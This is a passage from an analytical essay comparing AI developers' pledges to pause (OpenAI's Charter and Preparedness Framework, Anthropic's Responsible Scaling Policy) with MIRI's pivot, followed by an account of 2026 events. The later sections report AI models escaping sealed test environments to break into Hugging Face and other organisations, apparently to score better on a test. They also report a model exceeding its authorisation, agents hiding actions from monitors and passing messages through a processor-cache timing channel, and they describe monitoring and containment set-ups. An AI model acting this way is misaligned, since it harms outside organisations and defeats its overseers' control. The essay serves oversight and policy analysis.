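Anthropic still had the essay on its website in July 2026. The essay is the closest any of these companies has come to promising what MIRI did, because it describes a new main job for the whole organisation. Outsiders could see whether Anthropic had started that job, but not whether its researchers had already found reasons to start.

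### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The company feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

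Following this clause would require OpenAI to give up far more than MIRI did in its pivot. The clause would apply if a careful rival were close to success, no matter how hard alignment is, so learning that nobody could align a superintelligence would not trigger it. At most, the clause could help alignment by removing one competitor, which would give the leading project more time.

The two-year condition no longer looks remote, since Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, thinks superintelligence could arrive within a year. But OpenAI would also have to judge that a competitor shared its values and took safety seriously. Companies rarely say that about each other, especially when it would oblige them to stop competing. Outsiders could argue that a rival qualified, but the Charter gives them no way to make OpenAI agree.

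It is unclear whether the promise still stands. In April 2026, *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive (Altman, 2026), set out five principles for the company's work, and stepping aside for a rival was not among them. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the promise. In June, OpenAI (2026) repeated the five principles in its public policy agenda as guiding its work. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website that month, with the promise still in it.

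Altman had written that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its principles change, but he did not mention the clause. He may have left it out because he now worries more about who controls AGI. According to Euronews, he wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer is to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. Helping one leading project finish first would concentrate the technology instead.

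*Planning for AGI and beyond* cites the clause as one of several protections built into the company, alongside others such as a cap on shareholders' returns and a nonprofit that could override the for-profit side. These protections were meant to make the company's other promises easier to believe, but OpenAI has since changed its structure. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured into a for-profit company.

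### What else OpenAI and Google DeepMind have promised

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI also promised to "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if the harms of releasing new systems came to outweigh the benefits. It gave examples of such harms, including helping malicious people and accelerating an unsafe race, but did not say how bad they would have to be or what it would do instead. A company could keep this promise by holding back its products while it trained stronger models in private. Holding back products would not help if the danger comes from a system that escapes before its release.

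The same text contains several proposals that sound more like MIRI's. OpenAI thought the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to slow the growth in the computing power they used, and that independent reviewers might one day need to check a project before training begins. It also wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run. But these were proposals for the industry, and OpenAI did not commit to stopping if others refused.

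Altman's 2026 principles are even vaguer about what would make OpenAI stop. He expects that OpenAI will at times have to work with governments and other developers to sufficiently solve serious alignment problems "before proceeding further with our work". Because that pause would be over alignment, it is more relevant to MIRI's argument than the Charter clause is. But Altman presents it as a prediction, and he does not say that OpenAI would wait if the others went ahead.

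OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023 and revised in April 2025, is much more exact. It sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the standard.

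An internal safety group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without similar protection. It would have to announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more careful than the other developer. The public can read the rules and the results that OpenAI chooses to publish, but depends on OpenAI to run the tests honestly.

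Google DeepMind promised no change of course in its April 2025 paper on technical AGI safety, which is a research plan. The researchers propose to train models well, partly by using AI to help people judge a model's work, and then to monitor and restrict each model in case the training fails. They assume that AI will improve without large, sudden jumps, so that they can test their methods on weaker systems first. They do not say what Google DeepMind would do if those methods kept failing.

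### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its 2023 essay, Anthropic also announced that it would soon promise to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. Six months later, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company acknowledged in *UK AI Safety Summit* that the idea came from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded.

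The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at level 2. It showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe, by which Anthropic meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded half the time on a set of tasks an AI would need to master to survive and copy itself without human help.

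Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever it could build stronger models but could not yet meet the safety requirements for them. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of its policy, which it said it was adopting "unilaterally".

To avoid overshooting a level by accident, Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. It aimed to make the tests sensitive enough to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective computing power at which danger would begin. Suppose the warning comes at 100 units and the danger at 600. A model tested at 99 units would not trigger the warning, but its next test would come at 396 units, still below the danger point.

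If a test gave a warning and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It could decide that the test had been too cautious, but it would then have to write new tests and amend the policy before resuming training. If the model really was close to the next level, Anthropic would not resume training until it had defined that level and put the security measures for it in place. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up the model), and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

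Anthropic judged all of this itself. Its board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic's policy allowed one exception. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic might loosen the rules after consulting governments, but ordinary competition did not qualify. In a footnote on how to measure risk, Anthropic wrote that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

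### How the pledge changed

For two years Anthropic revised the details but kept the pledge. In October 2024 it replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. It also dropped the sixfold margin because nobody knew how to measure one reliably, and admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin. In March 2025 it gave up its promise to define each new safety level before building models at the level below. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, May 2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

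On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, the company rewrote the whole policy.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains the unilateral pledge. Anthropic explained that the danger depends on every developer. It said that if one company paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently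 suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations, where "highly capable" roughly means able to double the speed of AI progress:

- **Anthropic has a clear lead.** It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
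- **Every close competitor has strong safety measures.** It will delay until its own measures are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if even one close competitor is careless. Anthropic also needs "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors before either promise applies, and it says it will often lack the information to be sure. That uncertainty leaves Anthropic free to continue under version 3.0, whereas under the 2023 policy a worrying but uncertain test result led to a pause while Anthropic investigated.

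Anthropic offered more openness in exchange. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report. If the decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Trust must also approve the report, and Anthropic must describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. This resembles the alarm it promised to sound in 2023, except that it would now continue to build while doing so.

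Outside reviewers have a larger role than before. Anthropic must bring in at least one when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves important information out of the public version. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to ask for a review and to approve the choice of reviewers. For other goals, Anthropic itself judges whether it has succeeded. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached one of them in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system to look for ways around its protections against biological weapons. Outsiders can check that the goal existed beforehand, but they mostly have to trust the company's judgment that it was met.

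In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, after some readers took version 3.0 to mean that it would pause only if one of the conditions applied. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, it still writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, a promise that is very hard to break because it only requires Anthropic to consider a pause. Anthropic used its freedom to pause in November, when it delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes.

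Version 3.4 also changed the definition of "highly capable". A model now meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. The second condition is not met if AI does a huge share of the research while overall progress stays steady. Anthropic excludes that case because it wants to detect when AI begins to improve itself faster and faster, and steady progress may just stay steady. But if human research were slowing down for other reasons, AI could take over much of the work before the second condition was met.

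### The critics' answer

Some people defended the rewrite by arguing that the original policy was always meant to influence governments, and that nobody should have read it as a promise to stop alone. Commenters argued about this below *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong. One cited an earlier essay about such commitments, which says that developers will delay "if needed", and thought it would be odd to read this as "unless other groups are not delaying".

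The policy's text shows that the critics are right. In 2023 Anthropic allowed an exception for a reckless rogue state, which it would not have needed if any reckless competitor released it from the pledge. Version 3.0 also states that the earlier policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

MIRI had never relied on the pledge. Two months after Anthropic made it, Bourgon told the Senate that it was inadequate. Commenters on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical LessWrong post, discuss Yudkowsky's remark that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had the slightest faith in the policy. But Yudkowsky also expects a less careful company to replace any that stops, which supports Anthropic's reason for changing the policy. MIRI and Anthropic agree that one company's pause would gain little time. MIRI concludes that governments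 must stop everyone, while Anthropic concludes that it should keep building and ask governments for rules.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic helps to create the competition it gives as its reason. Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices work and other companies copy them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take an interest in it. Mowshowitz likes this idea, but argues that by racing towards superintelligence Anthropic also encourages others to race, and that it could set a good example from second place.

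The history of the policy partly supports each side. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic did, and that these frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. So Anthropic is right that its example can change what others do. But the policy that set this example included a unilateral pledge, and Anthropic gave up that pledge when, by its own account, the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

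Semafor quotes a board member who wrote that the new system avoids "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had his crew tie him there so that he could not steer towards the Sirens once he heard them. A pledge to pause likewise binds a company in advance, which is useful because the company will most want to break it when competition is fierce and the next model is valuable. Besides gaining time, a pause might make a company's warnings more persuasive. In 2023 Anthropic said it might one day have to convince the world that AI could not be made safe, and governments would have more reason to believe a company that had stopped selling new models.

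Anthropic has a good argument against leaving a promise in place when it expected to break it, since people might rely on the promise until then. It could have met this objection with a weaker promise that held whatever its competitors did, for instance to pause for three months and publish its reasons. It would probably have kept its place at the frontier after a pause of that length.

### The promises side by side

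| Text | Trigger | Who judges | Action | Could outsiders check? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter (2018) | A careful rival is close to AGI | OpenAI, case by case | Stop competing and assist the rival | Partly: they could judge the rival, but not compel OpenAI | Online in June 2026, but absent from the 2026 principles |
| OpenAI, *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) | Harms of releases outweigh benefits | OpenAI | Change release plans, in an unstated way | Only the change, not the reasons | OpenAI has since changed the structure that backed it |
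| Anthropic, *Core views* (2023) | Safety proves unsolvable, or nearly so | Not stated | Gather evidence and sound the alarm; perhaps support a halt | Only the action | Online in July 2026 |
| Anthropic, RSP 1.0 (2023) | Capability outruns safeguards | Anthropic | Pause training or delay release | Partly, from published test results | Pledge dropped in February 2026 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | A model reaches the Critical level | OpenAI's leadership, with board oversight | Halt development until it specifies safeguards | Partly, from what OpenAI publishes | Replaced the 2023 version |
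| Google DeepMind, paper on AGI safety (2025) | None | Nobody | None | Nothing to check | A research plan |
| Altman, *Our principles* (2026) | Serious alignment, safety or societal problems remain unsolved | Not stated | Expects to work with others before proceeding | No | Current principles |
| Anthropic, RSP 3.4 (2026) | Unsafe and highly capable model, with a clear lead or only careful competitors | Anthropic, with some outside review | Delay; otherwise "strongly consider" a pause | Partly, from Risk Reports and reviews | In effect since July 2026 |
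| MIRI's pivot (2020–2024) | Alignment very unlikely to succeed in time | MIRI's leaders | Put policy and communications before research; part with the Agent Foundations team | The action yes, the failed private research no | Carried out |

MIRI began advocating a halt because it believed alignment research would not succeed in time. Of the developers' promises, the pledge in RSP 1.0 came closest to this reasoning. It required Anthropic to stop whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, even if it had not concluded that alignment was impossible.

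### Pausing a model and changing an organisation

A pause under the original RSP would still have been a much smaller change than MIRI's pivot. Anthropic planned to use the pause to work on the missing security measures and then resume training. Its business partners would have kept access to existing models, so much of its revenue could have continued. The company would have kept the same staff and purpose.

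People would not necessarily have learned much about alignment from such a pause, either. Most of the measures that Anthropic had to complete before training a level 3 model were meant to stop criminals from stealing it. A company with poor computer security could fail to complete those measures even if its model was perfectly aligned. A company could also pass every test on every model and still be in Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, since that scenario might look like the optimistic one until late.

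But the 2023 pledge could have changed the whole company's course without anyone having to announce that alignment was too hard. Anthropic wrote then that the higher safety levels might require research breakthroughs, because nobody could yet give positive evidence that a very capable model was safe. If those breakthroughs had taken five or ten years, the pledge would have kept Anthropic from training stronger models all that time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to wait that long only if it stays ahead of everyone else or all its close competitors are careful too.

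None of the developers has said how many failed methods or years without a breakthrough would lead it to give up on building superintelligence. MIRI did not set such a limit in advance either. When it decided the field was too slow, it had about 9 years left by its researchers' median estimate, and it had no commercial reason to wait for more evidence.

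## What the developers did in 2026 when warning signs appeared

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Most of their earlier promises had concerned possible future dangers, and they now had to decide whether the break-ins were the kind of evidence they had said they would act on.

### The break-ins and the resignation

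In July, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. The models got out of their sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, apparently to do better on the test. Nobody had told them to do this. According to *AISN #78*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, they were loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI noticed. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they hacked four other services.

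Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed environments, beginning in April, and that one had uploaded malicious code to a software repository. It told Congress in a letter that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", but later backed away from this claim. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that includes the letter. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

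A misconfiguration explains how the models could get out, but not why they attacked strangers' computers once they were out. Engineers know how to fix a misconfiguration, but if the problem is what the models pursue, the solution is alignment, and nobody has a reliable method for that. A company that attributes such incidents to bad engineering will rarely find evidence that alignment is too hard.

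On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and said he was leaving the industry. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and complained that researchers see the dangers clearly but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he did not call the companies' safety work fake. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, but that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners.

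Evan Hubinger, who had compared alignment proposals at MIRI in 2020, now leads alignment science at Anthropic. The day after Coxon's announcement, he wrote that Coxon was right about what people at the company believe, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was doing what it could but still lacked a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. The Next Web took this to mean that Anthropic is not on a path to a plan, which is stronger than what he wrote. Anthropic meanwhile continued to build more capable models.

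### What OpenAI stopped

Right after the July break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code and decided case by case what else could resume. On 18 August, it announced a wider slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it was delaying its largest planned training run until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the model was aligned. The largest run started on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

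Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied it was simply reacting to the break-in. OpenAI had another reason to slow down, because on 7 August it had decided that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking, which triggers the halt in its Preparedness Framework. It continued the Astra work that met its strictest security rules and kept many other jobs paused until they complied. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating, and two days later it began to release the model, reserving the most powerful hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

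The framework thus worked roughly as written, with OpenAI judging both the danger and the safeguards. But the rule that applied concerns how much damage a model could do by hacking, so OpenAI could follow it fully without learning whether anyone can align a superintelligence. The condition on the largest run, that there be more evidence of alignment, is closer to MIRI's concern. OpenAI added it after the break-in and said its standards now had to go beyond the framework.

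OpenAI also admitted that it had not been monitoring every run in which models used tools. Under the new system, detectors continuously inspect a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If an alarm concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within thirty minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models. The thirty-minute rule is more exact than almost anything in the developers' larger promises, but it covers only a single run, and no developer has a comparable rule for when the whole company should change course.

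On 20 September a model in training found another way out of its training environment, through a mistake in the set-up of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. OpenAI had by then replaced the live internet in that environment with an "offline world", a stored copy of web pages where models could practise browsing. OpenAI contained the incident and paused both the training and the internal use of its frontier models. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

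OpenAI stopped more of its work after the September incident than after the one in July, even though the September incident did far less harm. In August it had kept smaller training runs going. This difference is the best evidence that the company had become quicker to stop.

On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, OpenAI cited the model as an example of holding back a model when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

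Of OpenAI's decisions that year, this one had the most to do with alignment, because a model that exceeds its authority is failing to do what its developers intend, even if its surroundings are secure. But the decision delayed customers only briefly, and OpenAI had released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 19 November. The delay produced real progress if OpenAI found and removed the cause of the earlier model's behavior, but if it trained the model until it passed the tests, MIRI would call the result another shallow patch.

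### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic halted external evaluations of its models' hacking ability and paused reinforcement learning for several weeks in environments it considered higher-risk. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described these steps on 31 August. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the company's aim to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Halting evaluations is a strange precaution, though, because it prevents accidents during the tests but leaves the company learning less about what its models can do while the halt lasts.

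In November Anthropic delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, longer than either of OpenAI's pauses. Delaying early training is also more useful than delaying a release, because by the time a model is ready for release, the company already has it on its computers. A dangerous model can do harm without being released, as OpenAI had never intended to release the model behind the Hugging Face attack.

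### Appeals to slow down together

In June, before any of the break-ins became public, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it supported giving the world an option to slow or pause AI development. The Center for AI Safety described this as a proposal for the industry to slow down collectively.

On 28 July more than a thousand employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that some companies might be close to fully automating AI research, after which AI could improve too fast for people to oversee. The employees asked the US government to support international work on the technical and legal tools that would let everyone slow down and check that the others had. They did not ask their employers to slow down, and acknowledged that competitors may overtake a company or country that slows alone.

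The request is close to MIRI's proposal for an off switch, and people with very different estimates of the danger could sign it. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz observes that many disagreements about whether to slow down come from different expectations of how fast AI will advance without a slowdown.

Amodei went further on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He said he had changed his mind because AI was starting to help build its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He believed that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time for alignment (quoted in the Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).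 He thought that within six to twelve months, without more care, misaligned agents might build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

His plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer would give outsiders the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and its training methods and report incidents.
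2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances unchecked. Some of this would need help from governments.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, without letting China overtake them in the meantime.

Anthropic committed to the first step, whatever its competitors did. That step makes a company easier to watch, but only the second and third would slow it down, and both depend on other people agreeing. Amodei said he was not calling for a halt to training or technical progress.

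Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would bring in evaluators too. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the supporters. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the July attack, which came from inside a laboratory.

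Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was the most sceptical. On 15 September he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. That summer he had written in the Wall Street Journal that it seemed dangerous to treat an extreme concentration of power as the only safe path for AI. His concern is reasonable, since an agreement among a few leading companies to limit progress could also protect them from competitors. But without an agreement, each leading company has to decide alone how much of its lead to risk.

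### October to December

OpenAI's October explanation of how it had come to resume training was mostly about security. The company had assigned teams of agents, powered by its best hacking models, to escape from its research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and broke out of virtual machines, the simulated computers meant to keep a program away from the real one. Some reached the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that supposedly isolated agents passed messages to each other by changing data in a processor's cache, its fast short-term memory, and timing how long the data took to load.

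OpenAI fixed the problems the agents had found, and reported that the agents had found no route to the internet they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that take more effort, and a stronger model may find routes that these agents missed. MIRI has the same general worry about safety methods tested on weaker systems.

In a pilot review earlier in the year, the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the groups had not verified this when they published.

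OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and says it will continue to do so until improved safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget notes that OpenAI did not describe those improvements. OpenAI also requires safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that it can go ahead safely. In its November post, OpenAI explained that it relies heavily on isolation during research because "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". The new measures let the company continue training models whose alignment it does not fully trust.

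Meanwhile the companies released more capable models. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that by 19 November Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI two models in its GPT-6.2 series, and Google two models called Hydrogen and Neon. He calls OpenAI's new outside evaluators "somewhat embedded", so Altman at least partly kept his promise within about two months.

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November. The offering raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, making it the largest ever, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Anthropic's investor filing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. In September, Amodei had cited the same process as a reason to slow down.

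### The responses compared

The five questions from the start of this comparison give the following picture.

| Response | Conclusion | Who judged | What stopped | What started | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Safeguards must catch up with capabilities | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models for release, two weeks; largest run until 28 August | Wider monitoring, stricter isolation | Delayed research; about 20% computing overhead on monitored work |
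| OpenAI, September | Containment was too weak | OpenAI | Frontier training and internal use, 11 days | Large-scale attacks on its own defences | 11 days and the computing power for the attacks |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not meet safety standards | OpenAI | One release | More safety work before release | A few weeks' delay before the next version |
| Anthropic, August | Safety should come before speed | Anthropic | External hacking evaluations; higher-risk training for several weeks | More monitoring and guardrails | Delay |
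| Anthropic, November | Safety work needed more time | Anthropic | Early training of its next model, six weeks | Safety improvements | Six weeks of its competitive position |
| Anthropic, June proposal | The world needs an option to slow down | Anthropic | Nothing | A public appeal | Little |
| Employees' letter, July | Automated research may outrun oversight | More than a thousand employees | Nothing | An appeal to the US government | Little |
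| Amodei's essay, September | Safety needs perhaps a year or two more | Amodei | Nothing | Embedded evaluators, a campaign for coordination | Some secrecy |
| Altman's reply | The industry should pace itself | Altman | Nothing | Embedded evaluators | Some secrecy |
| Musk's reply | Amodei is right, but research will not slow | Musk | Nothing | Nothing | None |
| Zuckerberg's reply | An industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary | Zuckerberg | Nothing new; Meta had already delayed a model | Nothing | The earlier delay |

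The companies' pauses lasted weeks, and the people who asked for a longer slowdown did not begin one. The longest pause with a published length was six weeks, about an eighth of the shorter of Amodei's estimates of how much time alignment needs.

Coxon gave up a larger share of what he had than any company did. He ended his career in AI and lost his unvested shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but Mowshowitz reports that Coxon pledged in November to donate his equity. These sacrifices make it hard to dismiss what he says as marketing, though they don't show that he is right about the danger.

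### Did anyone carry out a conditional pivot?

OpenAI came closest to changing course in August, when it treated Astra as possibly Critical before it was sure. But it had promised only to halt one model until the safeguards were ready, so even perfect compliance would have left its main activity unchanged. Its promise to stop competing and help a careful rival played no part in these events.

In April, Altman had predicted periods when OpenAI would have to solve alignment problems with others before going further. The autumn of 2026 also looked like one of those periods, but OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, relying on its own repairs and not waiting for the industry to agree on a pace.

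Anthropic's case is harder to judge. Amodei raised an alarm in his essay, as Anthropic had promised in 2023 to do in its pessimistic scenario. But he expects an extra year or two to help a great deal, which fits the intermediate scenario, so on his view the condition for the bigger change of course has not been met.

Hubinger's statement doesn't show that it has been met either, since a company with no plan yet may still find one. But Anthropic had also written that it should assume it might be in one of the bad scenarios until it had enough evidence that it was not. It is hard to see how a company could have such evidence when it has no plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains the complaint that Anthropic's leaders have sounded very optimistic about control and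 that nobody can see how the company would ever decide to halt. The events of 2026 support the point about halting. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations and its head of alignment science said there was no plan, yet nobody at the company has said publicly whether this changes which scenario it thinks it is in.

### A beginning or a repair

The promised change of course has arguably begun. OpenAI stopped more work after a smaller incident, and both companies accepted delays while competing with each other and preparing to sell shares. Amodei publicly asked for limits that would bind his own company. A firm that has stopped three times has also learned how to stop, whom to call and what breaks, and it will find a longer pause easier to imagine. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission, a claim that Mowshowitz accepts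 in some cases and doubts in others.

Sceptics think that the companies are fixing safety problems so that they can develop AI faster. On the day before Anthropic's share sale, the Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement, which more than a thousand people have signed, including Nobel laureates. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center calls the company's attempt to build self-improving AI reckless. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that the signatories include people who want faster AI progress, people who want it to slow down, and a co-founder of xAI, a competitor. They can hardly all share MIRI's view of alignment, but they agree that Anthropic's conduct does not match its warnings.

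Calvin makes a similar case with a more detailed list, including deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, an in-house chip team and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing. He added that the company can raise standards across the industry much more effectively from the frontier. The dates are a fair defence against the charge of hypocrisy, but they don't show a change of course, because a company that had changed course would have to do something about its old commitments.

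OpenAI held back a finished model and Anthropic delayed training its next one, and both decisions gave competitors time they could use. Alberto mentions the more cynical view that Amodei's essay was marketing for the share sale. The essay may have helped the sale, since a dangerous product sounds powerful, but marketing does not explain either company's delay.

The repair reading fits the record better so far. OpenAI ended its September pause once it had strengthened its containment, and it released a model two days after rating it Critical. MIRI changed its main effort when it let its Agent Foundations team go, but both companies kept theirs on building stronger models. The other reading would become more convincing if a company held off training a model until it had a specific alignment result, and kept waiting even after a competitor overtook it.

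### Why MIRI and ControlAI want more than a slowdown

MIRI objected to slowing down before Amodei wrote his essay. In 2023, Yudkowsky rejected a six-month moratorium as too little. Amodei wants more time than that, but he also promises that progress "will still seem fast", and a slower race still leads to a first critical try at alignment.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against developing superintelligence, also wants far more time than Amodei does. In *A Narrow Path* (2024), the group's founder Andrea Miotti and several co-authors proposed that governments prevent anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years.

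The value of two extra years depends on how much work remains. Suppose superintelligence would otherwise arrive in three years, and pacing delays it to five. If alignment needs four more years of research, the delay lets researchers finish in time. If it needs thirty, they run out of time in either case, and the companies will have spent the two extra years making systems that are more capable and better contained but still not aligned. Amodei's plan is therefore good only if he is roughly right about how hard the problem is. A halt with no fixed end does not require anyone to know this in advance.

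Pacing might still make a halt easier to reach. Inspectors who can check that a company is keeping to a limit on how fast it develops AI have most of what they need to check that it has stopped, and embedded evaluators would give them some practice. The danger is that politicians and the public will think somebody has dealt with the problem because the companies paused and promised to slow down.

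## Whether governments could agree to a halt and enforce it

MIRI gave up most of its research for a plan that works only if governments agree to a halt and can stop each other from cheating. The calculation that compared policy with research included both conditions in h, the chance of a halt that lasts long enough to matter. In 2024 MIRI could only guess at h. By December 2026 it had campaigned for nearly three years and published a draft of the agreement it wants, and legislators in two countries had introduced bills to ban superintelligence.

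### What MIRI's campaign has produced

The book was MIRI's largest project. It reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, though MIRI says it cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. Its endorsers included the economist Ben Bernanke, a retired three-star general, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. That political range is useful because a halt that only one party supports may end at the next election.

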